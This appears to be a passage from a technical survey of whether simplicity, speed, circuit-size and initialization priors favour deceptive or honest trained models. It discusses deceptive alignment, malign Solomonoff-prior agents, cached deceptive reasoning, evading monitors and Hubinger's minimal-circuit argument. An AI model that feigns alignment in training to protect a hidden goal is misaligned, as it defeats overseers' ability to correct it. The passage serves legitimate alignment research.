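One program that matches the sensor's past output simulates our universe and reads the bits at the sensor's location. Its length is the number of bits needed to specify the laws of physics and the location. Another program simulates a different universe with very simple laws. Intelligent beings eventually evolve there and work out that someone elsewhere may be using the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions. They arrange for the bits at some easily specified place in their universe to match the sensor's output. When an important prediction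 comes up, they change the bits to influence whoever is relying on the prediction.

The second program can be short because it doesn't describe the beings or their plan, which arise from the simple laws as the program runs. To have much influence, such programs must have at least as much prior weight as the honest one, so the beings must identify an important stream to imitate using no more bits than the honest program needs to locate the sensor. Christiano argued that they probably could, because they would concentrate on streams that matter to someone's decisions, while the honest program must pick out one sensor from everything in the universe. Others dispute this.

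The derived-goal program also gets a complicated plan from a short description, but in Hubinger's argument the trained model is itself the deceptive agent, and it behaves well so that training won't change its goal. In Christiano's argument, the agents live inside a simulation that a program runs, and they match the data so that their program keeps its weight among the predictor's hypotheses. Carlsmith also notes differences in the kind of causality involved, and in whether the deceptive agents might be simulating the people they want to influence. He doubts that Christiano's argument should count for much, if anything, in predicting what SGD will find.

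The main reason for doubt is the amount of computation required. The second program has to simulate a universe for long enough for intelligent life to evolve before it outputs anything useful. The Solomonoff prior does not penalize this computation, but a real network can do only a limited amount for each output. A standard network with a trillion weights performs a few trillion arithmetic operations each time it runs, far too few to simulate the history of a universe. The world model of pure physics that Kirk and Hubinger discussed has a milder form of the same problem. A network that had to work out from the laws of physics who its trainers are and what they want would also need far more computation than any real network can do.

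## Run time: what different speed priors favour

In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the Solomonoff prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposed a prior that penalises run time as well as program length. Alignment researchers later took up the idea because deceptive reasoning takes time. But they use "speed prior" for penalties of very different strengths, which favour different programs.

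### Penalties that grow with the logarithm of run time

Leonid Levin had already combined length and run time in one measure, called Kt:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) },

where t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to output x. Doubling the run time adds one bit, whether it goes from ten steps to twenty or from one billion to two billion. Even 10^100 steps, far more than any real computer could carry out, add only 332 bits.

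Schmidhuber's prior is based on a procedure, set out earlier in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, that runs every program in phases. In phase i, each program p with length |p| ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so in phase 10 a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets four. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and has half its weight in the prior. A slow program finishes only in a late phase, so it contributes little.

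Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that this prior equals, up to a constant factor,

Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x), over all p that output x.

Length counts twice because a longer program gets fewer steps in each phase and also has less weight within the phase. Their own version counts length once:

Σ 2^-|p| / t(p, x).

In both priors, doubling a program's run time halves its weight, a penalty of one bit. The table gives the total penalty for each program in the running example, which is the number of times its prior weight has been halved.

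| Program | Solomonoff prior | Filan and colleagues' prior | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived-goal program (deceptive) | 20 | 42 | 62 |
| Stored-goal program (honest) | 200 | 220 | 420 |
| Check-and-switch program (deceptive) | 270 | 290 | 560 |
| Lookup table | 1 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion |

The honest program is four times as fast as the derived-goal program, but this gains it only two bits. Under Filan and colleagues' version of the speed prior, the derived-goal program's lead falls from 180 bits to 178. Under Schmidhuber's, it rises to 358, because that version doubles the penalty for length, which matters far more here than the penalty for time. For Filan and colleagues' version to favour the honest program, the derived-goal program would have to take more than 2^180 times as long to run as the honest one.

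Longer training does not change this. Filan and colleagues prove that slow programs lose their influence as the output grows, but only if their run time grows faster than a rival's. The derived-goal program takes four times as long as the honest one however many inputs they process, so the difference stays at two bits.

These priors were designed for prediction, and unlike Solomonoff's prior, they can be computed. But Schmidhuber's takes exponential time and Filan and colleagues' takes doubly exponential time, so neither is practical. Filan and colleagues also show that if a reasonably fast program generates a sequence, the number of errors made by a predictor using their prior grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. This bound doesn't help separate the honest program from the deceptive ones, because they all make the same errors in training.

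### A fixed price for every step

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger uses "the speed prior" for a family of priors. Some combine program length with run time, measured either on the worst input or as an average over inputs. Others use the size or depth of a circuit. The choice between worst case and average matters because a worst-case penalty doesn't count extra reasoning that a model does only on easy inputs, where it has time to spare.

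Shavit counts steps on an average input and leaves open how many bits each step should cost. The simplest penalty stronger than a logarithm charges the same for every step. If the exchange rate is r bits per step, a program's cost is

|p| + r × t(p),

and its weight is 2 to the power of minus that cost. The stored-goal program then beats the derived-goal program when

200 + 1,000,000r < 20 + 4,000,000r.

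This simplifies to 180 < 3,000,000r, so r must be above 0.00006. The stored-goal program beats the lookup table when

200 + 1,000,000r < 1,000,000,000 + 1,000r.

This simplifies to 999,000r < 999,999,800, so r must be below about 1,000. The check-and-switch program is longer and slower than the stored-goal program, so it ranks lower at every exchange rate.

| Bits per step | Derived-goal | Stored-goal | Check-and-switch | Lookup table | Winner |
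|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 60 | 210 | 280 | 1 billion | Derived-goal |
| 0.001 | 4,020 | 1,200 | 1,280 | 1 billion | Stored-goal |
| 10,000 | 40 billion | 10 billion | 10.1 billion | 1.01 billion | Lookup table |

The logarithmic penalty adds two bits for the 3,000,000 extra steps, or about 0.0000007 bits per step. It would have to be 90 times as large for the prior to favour the honest program.

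The range of rates that favour honesty looks comfortably wide, but its width comes from the invented figures. Suppose the derived-goal program needed only 1,000 extra steps. The lower threshold would then be 180/1,000, or 0.18 bits per step. If the training set were also small enough for a lookup table of 100,000 bits, the table would win above about 0.1. The stored-goal program would then not win at any exchange rate. (Counting the search routine and world knowledge that the table does without would lower the upper threshold further.)

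Arguments that some speed prior favours honest models do not reassure Hubinger, mainly because such a prior may exist but trainers would still have to find the right weighting of program length against run time. They can't avoid this problem by penalising only run time, because infinitely many programs can run for the same number of steps, so the weights would not have a finite total. Hubinger thinks counting logic gates may solve the problem, because a gate count penalises description length and computation together.

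The trade-off between run time and program length also depends on the machine. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can simulate another with at most a polynomial increase in run time, such as from t steps to t². Squaring the run times would raise the honest program's advantage from two bits to four under their prior. Under a fixed penalty per step, it would raise the difference from 3 million steps to 15 trillion. A penalty per step therefore means little unless one also defines a step.

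### Is it cheaper to store a fact or derive it?

Shavit argues that a suitable mixture of speed and simplicity would disfavour deception. The check-and-switch program does worse on both, so the result depends on whether the prior penalises storing the trained goal more than deriving it on every run. He expects the penalty for storing it to be smaller under most reasonable weightings of speed against simplicity, because finding a fact by search also involves considering several wrong candidates.

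Shavit's evidence comes from chess programs. Programmers keep adding rules of thumb that help the software choose which moves to examine. These rules make the program longer, but matching a few years of such improvements by searching more would take exponentially more computing power. This supports the general idea that stored knowledge can save a great deal of computation. It is weaker evidence about deception, since working out which behaviour training rewards may be much easier than finding good chess moves. He calls his intuition vague and suggests measuring how long models take to rederive facts, which he thinks researchers could do without waiting for much more advanced systems.

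A commenter suggested that a capable model would work out the trained goal during its ordinary planning, with almost no extra computation. Shavit replied, much as Kirk did to Hubinger, that an honest model could then do the same. A model that wants paperclips would still need the extra step of working out that pleasing people will eventually lead to more paperclips.

On this reply, the honest model is still faster, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose the derived-goal program uses 2,990,000 of its extra steps to work out the task and 10,000 to work out why to do it. An honest program that also works out the task at run time saves only the 10,000 steps. If it is five bits longer than the derived-goal program, as in Kirk's version of the pointer objection, the prior favours it only if the penalty per step is more than 0.0005 bits.

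Shavit's argument does not show that speed priors prevent misalignment in general. If a model becomes deceptive early in training and the order of learning affects the result, a prior over finished programs may not remove the deception. The argument also does not show that an honest program has the intended goal rather than a simple proxy for it.

### Memory and cached conclusions

The calculations so far assume that the derived-goal program works out the trained goal from scratch on every run. Hubinger objects in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a deceptive model with memory could work out the goal once and store the result. Only the lookup time would then count against it. If the lookup took 100 steps, the stored-goal program would win only if the penalty were above 1.8 bits per step, which is 30,000 times the original threshold.

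If the model stores its conclusion, the trained goal, in the weights, the goal's 200 bits bring the derived-goal program to 220 bits. It is then 20 bits longer than the honest program and loses the brevity that made it likely. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* makes a similar point about parameters, and adds that once a cached conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, SGD might keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it.

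A model with memory outside its weights can save the result of a derivation instead of repeating it in every run. Shavit accepts that there may be no effective speed prior if a model can carry such memory from one training episode to the next, because the whole of training becomes one long episode and the time spent on a thought is spread across it. In the running example, one derivation shared among a million runs adds only three steps to each. Shavit therefore recommends avoiding such memory. A commenter replied that trainers could still penalise thinking time within a long episode, for instance per chess move or per predicted word. That would discourage long deliberation in general, but it would not make a model repeat a derivation whose result it had already saved.

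A deceptive model can store some parts of its reasoning more easily than others. The conclusion "do well in training" may hold for a long time, but the model has to keep checking whether it is safe to stop cooperating. Carlsmith expects this check to be difficult if people monitor the model closely and set traps for it. It would be harder still if the model also tried to sabotage its trainers' work along the way, since it would have to avoid being caught each time.

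### Do fast solutions generalise?

Even if a speed prior ruled out deception, it might rule out useful models too. The lookup table is the extreme case, and *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives a less extreme one, loop inlining. A program can run slightly faster if its code spells out each repetition of a loop instead of counting them. But if no training example needed more than 20 repetitions, the spelled-out version may stop at 20 and fail on an input that needs 21.

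Hubinger also sets out the counterarguments. One is that varied training data would include cases that defeat many shortcuts, and a moderate speed penalty leaves some pressure towards general rules. Another is that people can solve complex problems even though the human brain, with its large memory and slow serial computation, plausibly favours stored knowledge over long chains of reasoning. Hubinger grants that this shows some promise for speed priors, but says it is unclear how much of the brain's success comes from this preference.

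Hubinger's more direct evidence against speed priors is double descent, a pattern in how networks of different sizes perform on new data. As networks get larger, their performance improves, then gets worse until around the interpolation threshold, where a network is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then improves again. He treats a network's size as a measure of its speed, because larger networks do more computation. The fastest network that fits the data would then be at the interpolation threshold, where generalisation is worst.

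A commenter disputed using size to measure speed, arguing that double-descent experiments vary a network's width (the number of neurons in each layer) and that networks with the same number of layers run at about the same speed. The disagreement is partly about whether to count all the arithmetic or only the steps that must happen one after another. A network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons does about 100 times as much arithmetic as one with ten layers of 100, but both have ten sequential layers.

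Hubinger similarly replies that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a penalty on depth alone need not hurt performance. Accepting this reply means giving up speed priors that penalise total computation. That may be acceptable if the aim is to prevent deception, since working out a plan from a distant goal seems to require several sequential steps.

Double descent is also limited evidence about speed priors because the experiments compare networks of different sizes, whereas a prior has to rank solutions within one network too. A large network can compute a function that a much smaller one could also compute, so poor results from networks barely large enough to fit the data do not show that fast solutions inside larger networks generalise badly.

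Hubinger is sceptical that a speed prior could solve the problem by itself, but he thinks a shift towards speed would probably make models safer, at some risk of making them less capable.

### Truthful reporters and imitators of human judgement

Researchers have also considered run-time penalties for a related problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine. The model may represent the tampering internally even though the predicted footage does not show it. The problem is to train a reporter, a component that answers questions about what is really happening.

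*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two reporters that training might produce. A direct translator converts the model's representation of the situation into terms people understand. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the camera footage. If someone tampers with the cameras, only the direct translator reports it, but the two reporters give the same answers wherever people can judge correctly, so training on those cases cannot distinguish them.

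Christiano and his co-authors hoped that a penalty on computation might favour the translator. The simulator has to work through a model of human reasoning to answer even one question, while the translator might only have to look up the answer. But the computation needed for translation grows with the size of the predictive model, and a very capable predictor could be far larger than any model of a person. They responded that neither reporter would have enough computation to be perfect, and that the translator could give more accurate answers with the same computation by reusing work the predictor had already done.

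In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger calls this argument fragile because it requires training questions hard enough that the simulator sometimes gets them wrong. The translator must also save enough computation to offset any extra length. If it were 10,000 bits longer than the simulator and saved a million steps, the prior would favour it only if each step carried a penalty of more than 0.01 bits. In the worst case that *Eliciting latent knowledge* tries to solve, there is no limit on how much longer the translator could be. The penalty needed could then be so high that the prior would favour a lookup table over both.

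### Fixed-depth networks limit run time without pricing it

A standard network does the same amount of arithmetic on every input, whatever its weights are. Even a weight of zero is normally still multiplied. An honest solution and a deceptive one in the same network therefore have the same run time, so a penalty on run time penalizes both equally.

The number of layers does impose a cap, because the network cannot compute anything that needs more sequential steps than its layers allow. In the running example, suppose the network is too small to hold the lookup table. With a cap of 2,000,000 steps, the derived-goal program cannot finish, and the stored-goal program wins because it is shorter than the check-and-switch program. With a cap of 5,000,000, all three programs can finish, and the derived-goal program wins by its full 180 bits, because the 4,000,000 steps the honest program leaves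 unused do not count in its favour.

Shavit proposes using such a cap to prevent deception. Trainers would run the network on its own output a small number of times, check its performance, and raise the number slightly if it does badly. In the example, they would find the honest program at 1,000,000 steps and stop well before 4,000,000. They would not need to know the exchange rate, but they would need to raise the cap in small enough increments and stop as soon as performance was good enough. Stopping is harder if performance keeps improving gradually, since trainers then have a reason to keep adding steps.

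Gradual improvement also indirectly disadvantages deception, because a model could use the steps it spends on deceptive reasoning to do the task better. Carlsmith considers a network with 1,000 layers and at most 10,000 sequential steps. A deceptive model that spends ten of those steps deciding to do well in training uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He generously estimates that a simpler goal saves 0.0001% of the parameters, and concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs this saving.

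But these percentages refer to different resources, so the comparison depends on how much 0.1% more computation and 0.0001% more parameters would each improve the score. Carlsmith treats the calculation as very rough and notes that a network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task or save its conclusion. He also thinks noise from other choices, such as when developers stop training, could obscure both effects.

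Training can penalise run time explicitly if the model can choose how long to run. A commenter on Shavit's post described a 2016 method in which a network runs repeatedly and, on each pass, produces a probability of stopping there. The final answer averages the outputs from all the passes, weighted by those probabilities, so ordinary training can adjust how long the network runs. Another commenter doubted that this would penalise long runs by itself, since later passes could produce larger outputs to make up for their smaller weights. A separate penalty for each expected pass would discourage long runs without relying on the averaging.

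Language models that write out their reasoning before answering also have a variable run time, because each token takes another pass through the network. Trainers can penalise longer reasoning by subtracting a small amount from the score for each token. At 0.0001 points per token, 200 extra tokens of deceptive reasoning would lower the score by 0.02 points. This penalty is measured in points of score and the thresholds above in bits of description, so comparing them requires knowing how strongly training favours shorter descriptions. The penalty also applies only to written reasoning, so a deceptive model that did its extra reasoning within the layers of a single pass would receive no additional penalty.

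## Circuit size, and whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive

Counting logic gates is one way to penalise stored information and computation together. A Boolean circuit is a set of gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, connected by wires without loops. Its inputs are binary digits, and each gate computes one digit from one or two others. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. For example, (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) computes XOR with four gates. Its depth is three because the longest path goes through an AND, the NOT and the other AND.

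A program can run one instruction a million times, but a circuit has no loops, so it generally needs new gates for each repetition. A short program that runs for a long time may therefore correspond to a very large circuit. A circuit also can't skip computation, since every gate produces an output on every input, even when that output doesn't affect the final result. However, circuits have no halting problem, because evaluating each gate once is enough to find the circuit's output.

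### A prior that needs only the number of gates

Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, define a prior by drawing circuits at random. In the version they had in mind, one first picks the number of gates, g, with probability 2^-(g+1), and then picks uniformly among the circuits of that size. The weight of a function is the total probability of the circuits that compute it. Their circuits consist only of NAND gates, which output 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise.

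This works because there are only finitely many circuits of each size, unlike programs with a given run time. The gate count also limits how long a circuit's description can be. Describing a circuit of a million gates requires specifying where each gate's two inputs come from, which takes about 20 bits per input, or 40 bits per gate.

If each extra gate halved a circuit's weight, the total weight of all circuits would be infinite, because the number of circuits grows too fast. With two inputs and ten gates, Wyeth and Sturtivant's upper bound on the number of circuits is about 2 × 10^16, while ten halvings divide each circuit's weight by only 1,024. The earlier comparison of OR and XOR avoided this problem by counting only the smallest circuit for each function.

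Circuit size doesn't depend on a choice of universal machine, which Wyeth and Sturtivant present as an advantage over Kolmogorov complexity, but it does depend on the choice of gates. An AND gate takes two NAND gates, an OR takes three and a NOT takes one, so converting a circuit to NAND gates can triple its size. Changing the universal machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to Kolmogorov complexity, whereas changing the gates can multiply circuit size, so a circuit of a million gates could gain two million more. Even in the tiny example, OR takes three NAND gates and XOR takes four, so OR's advantage over XOR falls from a factor of eight to a factor of two.

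The choice of gates matters less for their main results, which concern prediction errors. If a predictor always uses the smallest circuit that fits the answers seen so far, each error forces that circuit to grow by at least one gate, leaving aside ties between equally small circuits that predict different answers. So if some circuit of 500 gates computes the whole function, the predictor makes at most 500 errors, even if the function has 20 binary inputs and over a million possible input strings. But the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur. A predictor could be right throughout training and make its first error afterwards, as a deceptive model would.

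### Lookup tables are large but shallow

A circuit can look up an entry in a table of 2^30 (about a billion) one-bit entries by elimination. It pairs up the entries and uses the first input bit to select one from each pair, then pairs up the remaining entries and uses the second bit, and so on for 30 rounds. Each selection takes about three gates, so the circuit has about three billion gates. Its depth is only about 60, because each round adds two gates to the longest path. Doubling the number of entries doubles the circuit's size but adds only two to its depth.

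A penalty on size therefore weighs heavily against the table, while a penalty on depth favours it over any solution deeper than about 60 gates. The table isn't always the shallowest circuit. For example, a commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* noted that returning the last digit of an input needs no gates. Someone replied that realistic tasks are unlikely to have such shallow solutions.

The commenter also suggested a prior that counts wire length. If gates take up space, a billion of them fill a cube about 1,000 gates wide, so a signal may have to travel about 1,000 gate-widths to reach the output. A time penalty based on distance would discourage very large tables even without a separate penalty on size.

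Size penalties still allow a few memorised exceptions. Wyeth and Sturtivant show that a circuit can correct its answer for one particular input by checking every bit of the input, which takes at most 2 log₂ n extra gates, where n is the number of possible inputs. With about a million possible inputs, each exception takes at most 40 gates. A thousand exceptions take at most 40,000, which may be fewer than a rule without exceptions would need.

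### Scoring the four programs by gates

To compare the four programs from the running example, suppose that every stored bit and every step takes one gate.

| Program | Gates for stored bits | Gates for steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-goal program (honest) | 200 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,200 |
| Check-and-switch program (deceptive) | 270 | 1,010,000 | 1,010,270 |
| Derived-goal program (deceptive) | 20 | 4,000,000 | 4,000,020 |
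| Lookup table | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,001,000 |

The honest program has the smallest circuit. Measuring circuit size is the same as counting each step as one bit, which is well inside the range of bits-per-step rates that favoured the honest program earlier. The derived-goal program saves 180 gates by not storing the trained goal, so it would win only if its extra reasoning took fewer than 180 gates. If each program's steps had to happen one after another, a depth penalty would favour the lookup table instead.

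The result depends on what counts as a step. The usual pencil-and-paper method for multiplying two 64-bit numbers uses 4,096 AND gates before any additions. If every step were a multiplication like this, and a stored bit still took one gate, the honest program would need more than four billion gates, and the lookup table would be smaller, at about one billion. Hubinger acknowledges in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that it isn't clear why the balance that circuit size happens to strike would prevent deception, although he has no strong reason to think it wouldn't.

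### The conjecture that the smallest circuit is not deceptive

In 2018, Paul Christiano conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is not deceptive. His intuition was that if a circuit computes whether to perform well, and the result during training is always yes, a smaller circuit could omit that computation and always perform well. The smaller circuit would also be safer, since it could never arrive at a different result.

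In the easiest case, we can prove that the smallest circuit for a task is not deceptive. Suppose a deceptive circuit has one wire that carries its decision, with 1 meaning "do the task" and 0 meaning "pursue the other goal", and that this wire carries 1 on every input the circuit has to get right. We can replace the wire with a constant 1, then delete the gates that only helped compute the decision or only served the other goal. The new circuit is smaller and gives the same answers on all the required inputs, so the original was not the smallest.

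In the running example, this rules out the check-and-switch program, because deleting its test and its own goal removes 10,070 gates and leaves the stored-goal program. The derived-goal program can be reduced in two steps. Deleting the decision makes it smaller, but the circuit would still work out what the task is on every run. Storing the answer instead would take 200 gates, which is far fewer.

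A real circuit can spread the decision over several wires. For example, the decision could depend on whether two wires carry different values, in which case neither wire need be constant. In a large circuit, it could be spread over thousands of wires that are also used for other things. Christiano recognised this as an obstacle to a proof. The extreme case is a circuit that someone has obfuscated cryptographically, so that no practical method could separate its parts. Obfuscation adds gates, so a deliberately obfuscated circuit is unlikely to be the smallest. But the smallest circuit may be naturally tangled, because using the same gate for several purposes reduces the circuit's size. A proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists, though it would not have to give a practical way of untangling the original.

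The conjecture also needs a definition of deception that excludes some trivial cases. If the task is to predict a scheming opponent's moves, even the smallest circuit may have to reproduce the scheming. The distinction between upstream and downstream goals, from an exchange between Christiano and Wei Dai, helps here. A goal is upstream of the task if the system does the task as a means to that goal, and downstream if the system pursues the goal as a means to doing the task. Christiano's intuition concerns upstream goals, which look like unnecessary work. A downstream goal may be part of the most efficient solution, so removing it could make the circuit larger or less accurate.

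### Hubinger's reduction

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that the conjecture that minimal circuits are not deceptive is false under certain assumptions. The argument concerns circuits that learn, such as one that receives a set of labelled pictures and a new picture to classify. The smallest circuit that can handle many such tasks might search for a good rule each time instead of storing a rule for every task. Its small size would not guarantee that every rule it finds is safe.

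The formal argument goes as follows.

1. Describe a task as T = (X, A, p, P, r). X is a set of states and A a set of actions. p(x) is the probability of starting in state x, P(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a in state x leads to x′, and r(x, a) is the reward. A policy π chooses an action in each state, and V_T(π) is the total reward it can expect on task T. C(π, x) means that π behaves deceptively in state x, and a policy counts as deceptive if this is true of any state.
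2. Take n tasks, T₁ to Tₙ. Let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average expected reward across them is at least B. Assume that it works by searching for a good policy for whichever task it faces and then running that policy.
3. Assume that for one of these tasks, T_bad, the search returns a policy that behaves deceptively in some state.
4. Combine all n tasks into one larger task, T*. Its states are the states of all the original tasks, labelled so that states from different tasks stay distinct. Each state keeps its original actions, rewards and transitions, and no action leads from one task to another. The starting probability of each state is p*(x) = p_i(x)/n, where T_i is the task it came from. The required reward is still B.
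5. A run of T* is therefore a run of one original task, chosen at random, so V_T*(π) = (V_T₁(π) + … + V_Tₙ(π))/n.
6. A circuit earns at least B on T* exactly when it averages at least B on the original tasks. The same circuits qualify in both cases, so the smallest is the same. In symbols, π* = π_learn.
7. The states of T_bad are also states of T*. Since π_learn behaves deceptively in one of them, the smallest circuit for T* is deceptive.

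For instance, a circuit that gets rewards of 10, 8 and 6 on three tasks averages 8. On the combined task, each of these tasks comes up with probability one third, so the circuit's expected reward is also 8.

Hubinger shows that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks finds and runs a deceptive policy on one of them, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. He does not prove that such a set of tasks exists. He also uses "deceptive" more broadly here than the definition given so far. His main concern is any model that generalises badly enough to cause a malign failure, whether or not protecting another goal was its reason for doing well in training.

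A commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* pointed out that the proof uses no properties of deception. It would still work if deception were replaced with any other property, such as "turns left at some point". The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit performs a search. It only needs the smallest circuit for a set of tasks to have the property on at least one of them. The commenter added that the converse is trivial, because one task is also a set of tasks. The questions about sets and single tasks are therefore equivalent, and the proof doesn't answer either.

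Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but replied that he included the search to make the assumptions plausible. If the quickest way to find a good policy is to search for a short program that performs well, and the shortest such program is deceptive, then a task like T_bad should exist. The conclusion therefore depends partly on the earlier argument about program length, including its disputed step about how briefly an honest model could refer to the trained goal.

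### Would the smallest circuit search at all?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned the assumption that the smallest circuit would learn. People use machine learning for problems like image recognition because they can't write down a direct solution, but if one exists, it should be faster than a search that has to find it first. Shah argued that any reason to expect the fastest solution to leave out deception is also a reason to expect it to leave out the search and store the result. A circuit that handles several tasks could identify the task and then run a stored policy for it.

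*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* accepts that storing a separate policy for each task may take fewer gates than learning when there are few tasks, but argues that learning takes fewer when there are many. Suppose that each stored policy takes a million gates and a general learning circuit takes ten billion. For 1,000 tasks, storing takes only one billion gates. The two methods tie at 10,000 tasks. For 100,000 tasks, storing takes 100 billion gates and learning still takes ten billion.

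A stored table might be the best solution if only running time counted, because a program can keep a large table and read a small part of it on each run. But a circuit's size includes the whole table. In the discussion, Hubinger also gave the example of finding the minimum of any convex function, meaning a bowl-shaped function with no separate dips to get stuck in. He thought it would be hard to do better than something like gradient descent for a large enough collection of such functions.

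Shah agreed that a full table would not handle an infinite set of inputs, but he expected the fastest solution to combine very good rules of thumb for solving problems directly, rather than run a general search that works for any objective. Such rules would take less space than a table without requiring the kind of search in Hubinger's argument. The gate counts above show when learning takes fewer gates than storing a separate policy for every task, but not that it takes fewer than a compact set of rules. A search that tries every possibility could also grow as fast as a table. If the inputs have k bits and the search has to try 2^k candidates, it is not obvious that searching takes fewer gates than storing the 2^k answers.

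Other critics deny that search is the most efficient way for modern networks to do their training tasks, so they don't expect training to select it. Their claim is about what usually happens, whereas Hubinger's argument is about whether a penalty on computation could rule out deception in every case. A single set of tasks for which the penalty failed would show that it could not. The critics also note that training doesn't minimise the number of gates. The architecture fixes how much arithmetic a network does, and common penalties act on the sizes of its weights, though Arthur Jacot has proved a theorem that connects network norms with gate counts.

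*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* cites an argument by Ortega and colleagues that a system with limited capacity can learn how to learn, without explicit training for it, when its data come from a single source. A commenter doubted that their result covered a trained network that carries out its own search. Hubinger replied that their proof was narrower than their general point that a model can acquire a learning algorithm even when the task doesn't explicitly require one. The argument makes it more plausible that a trained network would contain a learning algorithm, but it doesn't show that the smallest circuit would contain one, or that what the algorithm finds would be deceptive.

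Christiano later wrote that he found Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his original question. He then asked the narrower question of whether the search for a small circuit can itself cause deception, or whether the cause is always something else, such as an unsafe search inside the circuit.

### Why the guarantee does not reach what the circuit finds

If the smallest circuit for a task contains a search, the search and the policy it runs must be as small as possible in total, so the policy itself may not be the smallest available. Suppose the search tests each candidate policy on 100 examples and uses a million gates per example, or 100 million gates per candidate. If it has just found the derived-goal program, which does the task perfectly, switching to the honest program would use about three million fewer gates in the final run. Testing even one more candidate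 would take far more gates than that, so the smallest circuit would stop searching.

The inner search would instead favour whatever it can find quickly. *Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that this will probably be simple programs, since they take the least information to specify. A penalty on computation for the whole circuit could therefore act much like a penalty on program length for the policy inside it. Hubinger grants that simplicity priors may have a similar problem. The shortest search program need not rank candidates by length, so a preference for short programs may not carry over to its inner search.

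Avoiding the problem would take a prior that reproduces itself: the best search under that prior would use the same prior for its own candidates. Researchers have looked for such a prior without success. One difficulty is that a small change to the prior can suddenly change which search is best, so many theorems that guarantee a fixed point don't apply, because they require gradual change.

Another approach restricts the circuit to a tree, in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. This is meant to prevent the parts of the circuit for different tasks from sharing components, so that each part would have to be the smallest for its own task. The argument is only a sketch, and a tree can still use one gate for different tasks on different inputs. Trees can also be extremely large. To compute whether 1,024 digits contain an odd number of 1s, an ordinary circuit can use 1,023 XORs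 of four gates each, or 4,092 gates. Each XOR uses both of its inputs twice, so a tree built the same way needs two copies of everything that feeds into each XOR. It reads input digits 1,048,576 times in total.

Another proposal gives the model a tool for testing candidate programs and counts each test as fewer gates than it would normally need. If a test counted for a thousandth of its usual gates, each further candidate in the example above would add the equivalent of 100,000 gates, so the search could test up to 30 more before using up the three million gates it might save. But the model could disguise other computations as tests so that they also counted for fewer gates. If tests counted for almost no gates, most of the remaining count could come from generating candidates, which would again favour programs that are easy to generate.

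Trainers could also have the model write out the program it finds and penalise only the time that program takes to run. The model could then solve the problem first, without penalty, and write a program that just returns the answer. Hiding the particular problem until the program is finished would prevent this, but then the model could not tailor the program to the problem, which was the reason for searching.

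Christiano suggested that the people who judge the model's answers could trust a prediction less when an unsafe inner search produced it, if they know a safe search method that works as well. Training would then reward the model for using the safe method internally. He was unsure whether a penalty on computation could work at every level in this way, but thought the idea plausible enough that researchers should not abandon such penalties because of Hubinger's counterexample.

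## Volume in weight space: random initialization and the size of basins

Program length and gate counts describe a network indirectly, through a program or circuit that does the same thing. Another approach starts from the weights. Before training, developers usually draw each weight at random from a normal or uniform distribution. The initialization prior of a function f is the probability that such a draw produces a network that computes f:

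P(f) = ∫ 1[w computes f] p(w) dw,

where w is a complete set of weights, p(w) is the distribution they come from, and the bracketed term is 1 if the network with weights w computes f and 0 if it doesn't. P(f) is the share of weight space that computes f, counting each region by how likely a random draw is to land in it. The single neuron in the first section, which could produce OR but never XOR, was a small example.

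### Random networks with seven binary inputs

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis estimated this prior for a network small enough to sample thoroughly. It took seven binary digits and returned one. It had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers. The network could compute almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible lists.

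If all functions were equally likely, each would have probability 2^-128. The chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would then be less than one in a billion billion. In fact, some functions came up again and again. Their frequencies closely followed a rule in which the function of rank r has probability

P = 1 / (r × ln 2^128), or about 1 / (89r).

Under this rule, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the thousandth most common about 0.001%. Extending the rule to the rarest function gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities far below one in ten billion. Drawing the weights from a different distribution hardly changed the curve.

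The common functions were all simple. Valle-Pérez and his co-authors estimated complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads the 128 answers in order and counts the new patterns. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, also correlated with probability. These measures are computable stand-ins for Kolmogorov complexity, and they can miss regularities. For example, Lempel-Ziv compression would detect no pattern in the binary digits of pi, although a short program can print them.

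### Why common functions have to be simple

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a bound that applies to many systems besides neural networks. For a network, it can be written

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where K̃(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the architecture but not on f. If a were 1 and b were 0, a function with a complexity of 20 bits would have a probability of at most about one in a million, and one with 60 bits at most about one in 10^18.

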